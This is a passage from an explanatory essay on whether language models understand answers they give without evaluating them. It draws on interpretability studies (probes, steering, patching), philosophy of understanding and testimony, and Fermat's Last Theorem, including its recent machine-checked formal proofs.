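# Whether language models understand the answers they give without having evaluated them

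## The question and how a model answers at once

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models and usually give true answers to factual questions. But a model can arrive at a true answer in more than one way, and it is not obvious how much it understands of its answers or whether it has checked them.

Owain Evans (2024) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo whether Fermat's theorem is false in *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a dialogue on the AI Alignment Forum. The model answered "No" without first writing any reasoning. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the model's answer is correct. Few mathematicians can follow the whole proof, and Evans is confident that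 the model did not evaluate it before answering. Most people who would give the same answer have not worked through the proof either.

Here, "No" is an immediate answer, meaning that the model gives it without first writing any reasoning. Evaluating a claim means working out from evidence, calculation or proof whether it is true, rather than recalling that people believe it. The question is what a speaker can understand of an answer it has not evaluated, and how sure of that answer it may be.

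### From the question to the word "No"

The model first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to a shared memory, because a layer adds its contribution without wiping out what earlier layers left there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the work of one layer, leaving out some rescaling, as

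hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, and h′ₗ is the stream after that layer's attention has added its output. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, and researchers often find that the model retrieves facts there. Since every step is an addition, the final vector is the original token vector plus everything the layers added.

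In the Fermat case, the vector at the last position has to combine the relevant information from "Fermat", "theorem" and "false". The right answer changes when "false" becomes "true", so an association between Fermat's name and the word "true" is not enough to produce it. A single "No" doesn't show that the model used the word "false", but this can be tested by asking the question once with "false" and once with "true".

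At the end, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If "No" and "Yes" were the only tokens, with scores of 5 and 2, "No" would get a probability of about 95 per cent. That is the probability of a word, and it may or may not also measure confidence in a theorem. The whole computation from tokens to probabilities is one forward pass. In the standard design the number of layers is fixed, so the model has the same number of steps to answer a question about Fermat's theorem as one about the capital of France.

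Training sets the numbers that the layers use. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of human writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts it to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model can continue a text whether or not the text is true. Developers then train the model further to answer questions, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and training makes the kinds they rate highly more likely. Evans holds that this second stage makes models more truthful than pretraining alone does, partly by giving more weight to the kinds of source that led to truthful answers. Neither stage requires the model to go through Wiles's proof.

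When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, called a chain of thought, it is no longer confined to a single forward pass. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so later steps can use earlier results. Evans thinks the reasoning is much more likely to cause the answer in this case, though he notes that models sometimes write reasoning they do not follow. He also judged in early 2024 that the gains were modest for many tasks. That judgment is now outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes newer "reasoning systems" that do markedly better in mathematics, coding and science.

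A chain of thought can still contain unchecked claims. Halfway through a long solution, a model may write that, by Fermat's Last Theorem, no such numbers exist. It produces that sentence through forward passes, like any other, and has usually checked it no more than it checked the bare "No".

### Evans's argument

Evans thinks that a model answering at once has some understanding of what it asserts and is not merely parroting a human text. He argues for this from three premises.

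1. When a model answers at once, what causes the answer is usually the answers that people gave in its training text, weighted by relevance and by signs of truthfulness. The model has not weighed the evidence.
2. After answering, the model can sometimes explain why the answer is true.
3. Explaining why a claim is true depends on understanding its content.
4. So a model can have some understanding of an answer that it did not evaluate.

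Evans calls these views "quick takes". The dialogue reports no new experiments, and he says solid evidence supports some of its points while others are more speculative. He includes "usually" in the first premise because he allows that a model might sometimes evaluate a claim without writing anything.

The conclusion is modest, and much of its appeal comes from how ordinary the human parallel is, but the argument relies on an explanation the model gives after it has answered. To explain its answer, the model runs new forward passes, one for each token, and the input now contains both the question and its own "No". A good explanation is evidence of what the network can do with the claim in those later passes, but much weaker evidence about the single pass that produced "No". The model could have answered just from the theorem's name and the fact that people call it proved, and used its knowledge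 of whole numbers and exponents only when someone asked why.

How much this matters depends on what "understand" means. It can mean a standing ability, in the sense that a French speaker understands French even while asleep. A good explanation afterwards is decent evidence that a model has such an ability, whatever happened in the first pass. But checking whether the model understood the answer as it gave it requires examining the first pass itself.

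The other gap is more awkward because it affects Evans's own example, Fermat's Last Theorem, which he says a model will assert without being able to explain it by correct reasoning. The second premise then fails, so the argument doesn't show whether the model understands the theorem. One could test this by offering 3² + 4² = 5² as a counterexample and seeing whether the model replies that the exponent must be greater than 2, or by asking what the theorem implies about cubes. These questions test grasp of content, which means understanding what a claim says, and answering them doesn't require a proof. Explaining why a claim is true requires more, so it is a poor test of understanding on its own.

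A sceptic will also doubt the third premise. For well-known facts, the training text contains the standard explanation as well as the answer. If a model can reproduce the answer without understanding it, it is not clear why it could not do the same with the explanation.

### Looking inside the forward pass

Researchers with access to a model's internals can narrow the gap in time by recording the residual stream during the pass that produced the answer. Even when the answer is one word, the stream can contain much information that does not show in the next-token prediction. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews work that recovered such information, including grammatical structure and factual associations.

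That state is hard to read because single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that stand for an entity or a property. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect such a property from the vectors. To build a probe for truth, they run many labelled true and false statements through the model, save the vector at a chosen layer and position for each, and fit the classifier to the labels. One simple version subtracts the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones, then measures how far a new vector points along the resulting direction.

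*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe on Llama 3 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, told true statements from altered, false ones with over 95 per cent accuracy at all the middle and late layers. However, some of a probe's accuracy may come from the probe rather than the model. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) describes a control in which researchers shuffle the labels at random and train the probe again. A probe that does well on random labels is memorising its examples, so the relevant measure is how much better it does on the real labels.

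Even a probe that passes this control shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates this with a small network that takes three numbers, i, j and k. Its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. Given 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j from the first unit without error, but changing that unit's value from 5 to 100 leaves the output at 9. The network therefore doesn't produce its answer by adding the first two numbers and then adding the third.

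Changing the 5 is an intervention, and interventions are how researchers find out whether a model uses what a probe has found. There are two main kinds. Steering adds a vector v to the internal state, at a strength α that the experimenter chooses:

h̃ = h + αv

Ablation removes part of the state. To ablate a direction w, one subtracts whatever part of the vector lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

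Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along w = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). The model then continues its computation from this altered state. If its answer changes as the feature's supposed meaning predicts, that is evidence that the feature contributed to the original answer.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, ran both kinds of test on immediate answers. They gave five small models (2 to 14 billion parameters) statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as a reply. For each model they searched for a direction that would change "No" to "Yes" when added on a false statement, change "Yes" to "No" when ablated on a true one, and leave replies to unrelated requests mostly unchanged. A single direction switched the answer in every case for four models and in 98.6 per cent of cases for the fifth. The effect was strongest between 60 and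 75 per cent of the way through the layers.

So something in the forward pass controls these answers, and experimenters can manipulate it. But it may not represent truth, because Yu and colleagues trained their directions to produce the switch, and a direction that represented only "answer Yes" would also pass both tests. In some of the models, they found up to five directions at right angles to one another that produced the switch.

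An older experiment comes closer to showing what the model's state is about. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. They also ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and saved the residual stream. Then they reran the Chicago prompt, swapping in the saved vectors one at a time, a method known as patching, and measured how far each swap moved the verdict towards TRUE. Three groups of vectors mattered. The first was over the city's name, the second was at the very end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce the verdict, and the third was over the statement's last word and full stop, before the request for a verdict. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the third group stores whether the statement as a whole is true. This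 is a hypothesis, but patching supports it better than a probe alone could.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), following the philosopher Harding, sets three conditions for saying that a model's state represents something. The state must carry information about the thing, the model must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. A successful probe is evidence for the first condition. To test the second, researchers remove the information and see whether performance falls. To test the third, they shift the state towards the correct value and see whether performance improves, as it should if the state was wrong.

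Interventions can mislead too. Barez and colleagues point out that when an ablation changes nothing, the model may still have been using the ablated information, because it often stores the same information in several places. Steering can also work in an unintended way, by disturbing several features at once. A successful intervention is good evidence that some part of the state affects the answer, but weaker evidence about what that part means.

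Nearly all of this work concerns short, plain facts, which are very different from Fermat's Last Theorem. But it lets us ask more precise questions about the "No". Did anything in the model represent the content of the theorem while it was producing the answer, and did the answer depend on that representation? Did the model evaluate the claim at all in that one pass, or only recall a verdict? How confident was it, and how much confidence was justified, given where the answer came from? Can the model identify why it accepted the claim, when the explanation it gives afterwards may have played no part in the answer?

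## Grasping a claim, accepting it and knowing why it is true

People who say that Fermat's Last Theorem is true don't all understand it equally well. Take five of them:

- Anna heard the sentence on television and repeats it. She has no idea what the theorem is about.
- Ben knows what whole numbers and powers are, and he understands the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.
- Carla understands the equation too, and is good enough at arithmetic to test particular cases.
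- David knows that Andrew Wiles proved the theorem.
- Esther is a number theorist and can follow the proof.

These five positions cannot be ranked on a single scale, since David may have learned about Wiles from a newspaper and know less algebra than Ben. For more than 350 years, people could be in Ben's or Carla's position, but nobody could be in David's or Esther's.

### What Ben and Carla understand

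Fermat wrote his claim in the margin of a book in 1637, in words, not symbols. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) quotes an English translation that begins, "It is impossible to separate a cube into two cubes". Ben can see that this is the equation with n = 3, so he does more than recognise the formula by sight.

Now suppose someone offers 6³ + 8³ = 9³ as a counterexample. Ben can tell that this equation would refute the theorem if it were true. Carla can find out whether it is true:

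6³ + 8³ = 216 + 512 = 728

9³ = 729

The two sides differ by one. The theorem is about exact equality, so a near miss doesn't count against it, and knowing that is part of understanding the theorem.

A harder case is 1782¹² + 1841¹² = 1922¹², which appeared in a 1995 episode of *The Simpsons*. A calculator with a ten-digit display gives 2.541210259 × 10³⁹ for both sides, but Carla can tell without it that the equation is false. Powers of even numbers are even and powers of odd numbers are odd, so the left-hand side is an even number plus an odd number, which is odd. The right-hand side is even, so the two sides can't be equal.

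David could reject the same equation without looking at the digits, because Wiles proved that no such equation holds. He would be right, but his reason, unlike Carla's, would not help somebody who was wondering whether Wiles had made a mistake.

Ben and Carla can also work out what follows from the theorem. It mentions only whole numbers, but there can't be a solution in positive fractions either, because multiplying all three fractions by a common denominator would turn it into a solution in whole numbers. It also follows that the cube root of 2 is not a fraction. If it were some fraction c/d, then c³ would equal 2d³, which is d³ + d³, and this would contradict the theorem. There are much easier proofs, but deriving it this way requires only understanding what the theorem claims.

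So Ben and Carla grasp the content of the theorem. They can apply it, draw consequences from it and recognise what would refute it, although neither can prove it. Anna says the same words but can do none of these things.

### Grasping, judging and asserting

The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the standard account of how someone can understand a claim without accepting it. *Merely entertaining a thought, judging and asserting* (Künne, 2013) examines the key passage, from Frege's 1918 essay "Der Gedanke" ("The Thought"). Frege uses "thought" to mean what a declarative sentence expresses, something true or false that many people can share. He distinguishes grasping a thought, which is just thinking it, from judging, which is acknowledging that it is true, and from asserting, which is making that judgement known to others.

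Frege's best evidence that grasping a thought is separate from accepting it is the yes-or-no question. Someone who asks "Is Fermat's theorem true?" has to express the whole thought to ask about it, but hasn't judged it true or false. Frege thought that in science people usually grasp a thought and pose it as a question first, and acknowledge it as true only after investigating.

The history of Fermat's Last Theorem fits his view well. Mathematicians grasped the theorem for centuries before anyone could judge it by a proof. Some hoped it was true and others doubted it, which in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are different attitudes to the same proposition. They could also reason with it without deciding whether it was true. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that if a certain conjecture about elliptic curves was true, so was Fermat's Last Theorem. Number theorists could assert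 this conditional without asserting the conjecture or the theorem.

Frege doesn't explain how anyone grasps a thought. He called it perhaps the most mysterious process of all. On the usual reading, he believed that thoughts exist independently of minds and that thinkers somehow grasp them. Rousse argues against that reading in *Demythologizing the Third Realm*. The distinction between Frege's three acts doesn't seem to depend on who is right, since one can tell asking from judging without knowing what kind of thing a thought is.

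Even if understanding a claim is different from accepting it, understanding may not come first. In his 1991 article "How Mental Systems Believe", the psychologist Daniel Gilbert contrasts Descartes's view that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it with Spinoza's. As Gilbert reads him, Spinoza held that people accept an idea as they understand it and can only reject it afterwards. The philosopher Justin Steinberg adds that, on this "Spinozan" theory, rejecting an idea takes more effort than accepting it. If so, the theory can be tested, because people who are interrupted early should be left believing things they would otherwise have rejected.

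Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested the Spinozan theory in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*. In one experiment, they showed people supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A monishna is a star", and shortly afterwards told them whether each was true or false. On some trials, a tone interrupted people at that point and they had to respond to it. Interruption made them more likely to treat false statements as true later on, but not more likely to treat true statements as false, as the theory predicts.

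There is a problem with much of the evidence on this side, however. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, point out that studies of snap judgements often let people answer only "true" or "false". Somebody who has understood a statement and not yet made up her mind has no way to express that, so her guess goes down as a belief. (Yu and colleagues gave their language models the same two-way choice, which limits what a "Yes" from those models can show about acceptance.)

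The outcome also matters less than it might seem. Suppose Gilbert is right, and anyone who reads 1782¹² + 1841¹² = 1922¹² believes it for an instant. When Carla then thinks of the parity argument, she stops believing the equation but understands it just as well as before. So grasping and accepting still separate, only a little later than Descartes supposed. And on the Spinozan theory, the first acceptance doesn't depend on evidence, so it isn't evaluation either.

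### Borrowed and half-understood meanings

Anna is a difficult case for Frege's view that asserting means making a judgement known and that judging requires grasping a thought. On that view, it isn't clear what she asserts when she says that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. But it would be odd to say that she asserts nothing, because a listener could learn from her that the theorem is true.

In his work on meaning in the 1970s, Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because he relied on others in his community who could tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. In the same way, Anna's words can be about Fermat's theorem because mathematicians fix what the name refers to.

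In 1979, Tyler Burge extended this idea about what words refer to so that it also covered what people believe. He imagined a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, but who also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, since arthritis is a disease of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history and the same inner life, in a community where people use "arthritis" for pains in the thigh as well. There his belief would be true, but it wouldn't be about arthritis. Nothing inside the man differs between the two cases, so Burge concluded that what a person believes depends partly on how other people use words.

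Suppose someone thinks Fermat's Last Theorem covers squares as well as higher powers, and you show him that 3² + 4² = 5². He will probably say that he was wrong about the theorem, not that he had been talking about a different one. Burge's patient reacts the same way. So a person can have beliefs about the theorem while partly misunderstanding it.

It is less certain that this helps Anna, because Burge's patient knew a good deal about arthritis and Anna knows almost nothing about the theorem. Relying on experts can also settle what her words are about without giving her any of Ben's abilities, so she still can't tell whether 6³ + 8³ = 9³ would be a counterexample.

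A description by Dan Sperber, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, fits Anna better. He argued that people often hold beliefs they only half understand by including the unclear part in a belief that is clear. Anna may believe something like "what mathematicians call Fermat's Last Theorem is true". This is quite rational, because she understands that sentence and may have good reason to believe it, even though she relies on others to know what the theorem says.

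One philosopher, replying to a reader on the website AskPhilosophers (2012), thinks it "conceptually confused" to describe someone as believing a proposition without understanding it. But Sperber's description only requires Anna to believe a proposition she does understand, about what mathematicians hold, rather than Fermat's theorem itself.

The same thing happens to people who understand the theorem well. David may add that Wiles proved it by showing something about elliptic curves. The Conversation's *Proving Fermat's last theorem* explains that these curves come from cubic equations such as y² = x³ − 3x + 1 and are not ellipses. If David doesn't know that, he grasps the theorem as Ben does but only half understands his own account of the proof.

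### Whether understanding requires recognising a proof

All this assumes that Ben understands the theorem although he couldn't recognise a proof of it. Michael Dummett, a British philosopher of language and mathematics, gave the most serious argument against that assumption. In papers from the 1970s, he argued that understanding a mathematical statement consists in being able to recognise a proof of it when shown one.

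He starts from the idea that understanding must show up in what a person can do. If two people use a sentence in exactly the same way, it makes no sense to say that only one of them understands it. Ben can't check every case of Fermat's theorem, since there are infinitely many. The most he could do to show that he knows what it is for the theorem to be true is recognise when someone has established it. His understanding therefore has to consist in that ability, but he can't tell Wiles's proof from nonsense.

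Taken literally, this is hard to believe. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Kevin Buzzard, now a number theorist at Imperial College London, recalls that as a second-year graduate student he attended the first of the lectures in which Wiles announced the proof and found it "completely incomprehensible". It would be strange to conclude that he didn't understand what Fermat's Last Theorem claimed. Fermat could not have recognised the proof either, because it depends on mathematics that didn't exist in his lifetime.

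Dummett has a better reply than this suggests, because he doesn't have to count every possible proof. He drew on intuitionism, a school of mathematics that explains statements by what would prove them. For an intuitionist, a proof that every number has some property is a method that yields a proof for each number. Ben has such a method for Fermat's theorem, since he can calculate both sides for any given a, b, c and n and compare them. He can therefore recognise a proof of any single case, but not an argument that the two sides will always be unequal. If understanding the theorem also requires recognising such an argument, Ben understands it only in part. Otherwise, Dummett's view gives no reason to doubt that he understands it.

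The rival view, from Frege and later Donald Davidson, is that understanding a sentence means knowing under what conditions it would be true, and that people work this out from the meanings of its parts. Ben knows what "whole number", "power" and "equal" mean, and how "no" works. So he knows what it would take for the theorem to be true, namely that no choice of the four numbers satisfies the equation, whether or not anyone could ever prove it. His understanding does show in what he does, because he knows what to make of a supposed counterexample and can deduce that the cube root of 2 is not a fraction.

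Dummett would answer that these abilities show that Ben grasps single cases and some rules of inference, but not that he has any idea of a theorem being true with no possible proof. That seems a fair point, and it is where the two views disagree. But Wiles proved the theorem, so whether a truth could be unprovable no longer matters for this claim.

The truth-conditional view also makes better sense of the centuries before Wiles, when people were looking for a proof of something they already seemed to understand. That view implies that Ben understands the statement as well as Esther does, although she knows more about why it is true. Dummett's view, at least in its demanding form, implies that Esther understands the statement itself better than Ben does.

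### Relying on someone else's proof

David hasn't seen the proof, but he accepts the theorem because Wiles proved it. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). He argued that if one person has good reasons to believe that another has good reasons for a claim, then the first person has good reasons to believe it too, even without having the evidence. Hardwig pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. He concluded that either people can know things on evidence that others hold, or only the group has knowledge in such cases.

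Esther has a real advantage over David, but she also has to trust other mathematicians. Wiles's proof ran to 129 pages and, according to Bailey, relied on many results that others had published earlier. Esther has probably not checked all of those.

The events of 1993 show how such trust can fail. Wiles announced his proof in June, at the end of three lectures in Cambridge, and the news was on the front page of *The New York Times* the next day. According to Nautilus' *How Math’s Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke*, a journal then divided his 200-page manuscript among six referees. One of them, Nick Katz, spent two months checking his part line by line with a colleague, Luc Illusie. Whenever they couldn't follow a step, Katz emailed Wiles, who supplied a fix. In late August one of his explanations didn't satisfy them, and Wiles found that the proof had a serious gap. He worked on it for about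 a year, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. As Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts, he was close to giving up when he saw that an approach he had discarded would repair the proof. He published it in May 1995.

Someone who read in the newspaper in June 1993 that Wiles had proved the theorem might have accepted it only for that reason. Her belief would have been true and she would have had a good reason for it, but most philosophers would say she didn't know the theorem was true, because Wiles did not yet have a valid proof. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963 by showing that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. David says the theorem is true today for almost the same reason, and he does know it, because the proof he relies on is sound.

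A computer can now do part of the referees' work. Mathematicians rewrite a proof in a language such as Lean, spelling out every step, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in this form. Dozens of copies of its model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. The proof is 13 million lines long and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic was reporting on its own work, but Buzzard compiled the code himself and writes on Xena that "it checks out".

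The new proof follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument and covers prime exponents from 17 upwards. Other mathematicians had already formalised proofs for the smaller odd primes. Exponents that are not prime need little extra work. A solution with exponent 6, for example, would give a solution with exponent 3, because a⁶ is the cube of a². Every whole number above 2 is divisible by 4 or by an odd prime, and Fermat had proved the case of exponent 4.

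A second formalisation followed in November. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports that 1,000 agents produced a proof one-seventh as long in 28.7 hours. The agents had a head start of 47 proved lemmas from the first formalisation and a list of milestones. Buzzard's own project continues along a more modern route and is funded until September 2029, according to its page, Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*.

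Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is Fermat's Last Theorem. If it had "n greater than 20" instead of "n greater than 2", even a flawless proof would establish a different theorem. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. Human readers have to check Mathlib's statement, and Ben could do that with some help with the notation.

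Hardwig's chain of trust used to end with a person who had followed the argument, but it may no longer do so. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the proof in November 2026, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and declared "full confidence" in the result. One reason to trust such a verdict is that programmers have written the core of the checker separately in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. This is a good reason to believe the theorem, but it concerns the software and doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

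### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

The sum of two even numbers is always even. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* uses this example to distinguish seeing a pattern from having a proof. Trying 4 + 6 and 8 + 14 suggests the pattern. Writing the numbers as 2j and 2k explains it, because their sum is 2(j + k), which is also twice a whole number.

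Someone can hear the correct explanation for an event and still not understand why it happened. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a house burns down because of faulty wiring, and a father tells his young child so. The child now knows why the house burned down, in the sense that he can give the right answer, but he doesn't understand why because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Jonathan Kvanvig similarly argued that understanding requires grasping how pieces of information fit together, which someone can fail to do while knowing every piece.

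Alison Hills describes understanding why a claim is true as a set of abilities. Someone who understands this can follow an explanation of the claim and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, and do the same in similar cases where the reasons are slightly different. Other people can tell you the conclusion and even the reasons, but you can't acquire these abilities just by being told.

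David could learn an outline of Wiles's proof in a few minutes. Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. One can use those numbers to build an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), named after Gerhard Frey. Ribet showed that such a curve could not be modular, meaning it could not match a certain kind of highly symmetrical function. Wiles, with Taylor's help, proved that every curve of the relevant type is modular. The curve therefore can't exist, so no such numbers exist.

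This explanation is correct, and David could repeat it word for word. But some step of the argument must fail when the exponent is 2, because 3² + 4² = 5², and he can't say which step. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem Doesn't Need to Be Enhanced* (2019) notes that mathematicians spent centuries trying to explain this contrast between squares and higher powers. David is in much the same position as the child who has heard about the wiring.

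This kind of understanding can be partial. Carla sees exactly why the theorem holds for exponent 6 if it holds for exponent 3, and she could apply the same reasoning to 9 or 15 without help. She understands that step as well as Esther does, even though she has to take the case of exponent 3 on trust.

It also explains why many number theorists took little interest in having a computer check the proof. According to Quanta Magazine, they already considered the matter settled. Buzzard, who is more worried than most about errors in the literature, was 99.9 per cent sure of the proof beforehand, and he writes on Xena that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" new about the mathematics from the formalisation. His own project still has to produce, among other things, a document that lets people explore the modern proof. Anthropic's 13 million lines give David a slightly better reason to believe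 the theorem but won't help him explain why squares are different.

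## When an unchecked claim deserves confidence

Anna heard on television that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and David knows that Wiles proved it. Neither has checked the proof. David has the better reason to believe the theorem, but it isn't obvious how sure he is entitled to be, or whether Anna is entitled to be sure at all. The same difficulty arises for a model that answers "No" when asked whether the theorem is false, since its answer comes from what people have written.

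Philosophers call this kind of source testimony. It covers anything people learn from what someone else says or writes, from a witness statement to a newspaper report. David Hume thought no other kind of reasoning was as common or as useful, and that people could not live without it. Gelfert (2018) quotes him in *Testimony* and adds that most philosophers agree testimony gives people knowledge but disagree about how and when it does.

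### Trusting for a reason or by default

Reductionists, who trace their view to Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't rest on testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides them into two camps. One camp, the global reductionists, wants reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. But if I check one person's testimony by asking another, I then have to check the second person, and I will either go in a circle or never finish. Nor does anyone have time to confirm much of history or medicine firsthand. Testimony may also be too mixed to have one general level of reliability, because people are usually right about which music they like and less often about politics.

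Local reductionists require only that a listener have reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. This requirement is easier to meet with an old friend, but a three-year-old has no such reasons for believing her parents, and a tourist has hardly any for believing a stranger who gives him directions. Most people would say both are entitled to believe what they hear.

Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, say that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a reason not to. This justifies the beliefs of the child and the tourist, but it may also justify beliefs it shouldn't. In Jennifer Lackey's example, someone sees aliens drop a notebook containing what seems to be an account, in English, of tigers eating some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the account, but believing it would still be strange, because she has no idea whether aliens tell the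 truth, or even whether they use the words as we do.

A strict global reductionist would have to say that a language model is hardly ever entitled to an answer it hasn't worked out. In pretraining, the network receives almost nothing but text, so it can compare testimony only with more testimony. Although a model can check a sum, and developers train newer models on problems where a program tests the answer, neither helps with the date of a battle. Local reductionism would require the model to have reasons for trusting the particular sources of its answer. An immediate answer usually doesn't come from a single speaker, so those reasons would have to concern kinds of text, such as encyclopedias or forum posts.

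Trust by default looks much easier for a model, but it covers only what people assert. The training text also contains novels, jokes and the wrong options in multiple-choice tests, so a model would have to separate what writers put forward as true from everything else. Some non-reductionists also require the hearer to watch for signs that the speaker is wrong. Researchers could test a model for this by telling it that a claim comes from a website with a long record of errors and seeing whether its confidence in the claim falls.

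On one hybrid view, the hearer needs only enough reason that trusting the speaker isn't irrational, but the speaker must actually be reliable. This view seems the most useful for judging a model's answers, because we can investigate whether the sources were reliable without first deciding whether a neural network can have reasons. But we then have to know how reliable a large number of texts are when a model combines them.

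### An answer as a vote

Evans describes a simplified picture of how that might happen, adapted from a suggestion by Andrew Trask. Suppose a model has memorised its training documents. When someone asks a question, each document counts as a vote for the answer it would lead to, and documents that resemble the question more closely get more weight. Training on human ratings then adds weight to the kinds of document that led to truthful answers. The model gives the answer with the most weighted votes.

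Voting can do surprisingly well. Take three texts that answer a yes-or-no question, each right 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 texts, the probability that at least 51 are right is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

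where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k texts are right. This comes to about 98 per cent. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785, and it works in the other direction as well: if each text is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

This result depends on the texts being independent. If all 101 copy one article, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. The same is true if only 51 copy the article and the other 50 are independent, because the 51 copies always form a majority.

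The share of texts that give an answer can also differ greatly from the confidence the answer deserves. Suppose that "Yes" and "No" were equally likely beforehand, and that each text has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If 60 of 101 independent texts answer "Yes" and 41 answer "No", each of the 19 extra "Yes" answers multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds are then 1.5¹⁹ to 1, or about 2,200 to 1, so one should be more than 99.9 per cent sure. But if all 101 texts answer "Yes" because they were copied from one article, one should be only 60 per cent sure. A model that had only learnt to match the proportions in its training text would give "Yes" a probability of 59 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

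The same arithmetic shows how much extra weight a good source should have. A text that is right 90 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by 9. Five independent texts that are each right 60 per cent of the time together multiply the odds by about 7.6, and six by about 11.4. So the good text should outweigh five of the others but not six.

Nearly every text that calls Fermat's Last Theorem true relies on Wiles's proof and on the few specialists who checked it, so thousands of these texts together provide little more evidence than one extremely good source. A model might give the right answer because so many texts agree, but nearly all of the justification comes from the checking that Katz and the other referees did.

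Evans himself calls the voting picture inaccurate. It implies that a model evaluates something only when it writes out its reasoning, but models can solve elementary mathematics problems they have not seen before without writing out any reasoning. A vote among documents can't supply an answer that none of them contains. The picture may still be roughly right for facts that many people have written down.

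### What training does with good and bad sources

Chess players have ratings, which makes it easy to test whether a model can do better than everyone it learns from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict the next move in records of online games, without showing them a board or giving them the rules. One network learnt only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. The first two both reached a rating of about 1500.

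They did so only at a low temperature. Temperature is the number by which a model's scores are divided before softmax turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the scores of 5 and 2 gave "No" a probability of about 95 per cent. At 0.5, the scores become 10 and 4, and the probability rises to 99.8 per cent. When the temperature is close to zero, the model almost always picks its most probable option.

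Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in a position and the other 60 per cent split evenly among ten different mistakes. A network that matches these proportions plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, while one that always picks the most common move plays it every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting where every player faces the same positions, a network that only matches the proportions can't beat its best source, because its average result is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature makes the network favour the most common move, in effect taking a vote among the players. They found that most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, where the vote avoided a serious mistake.

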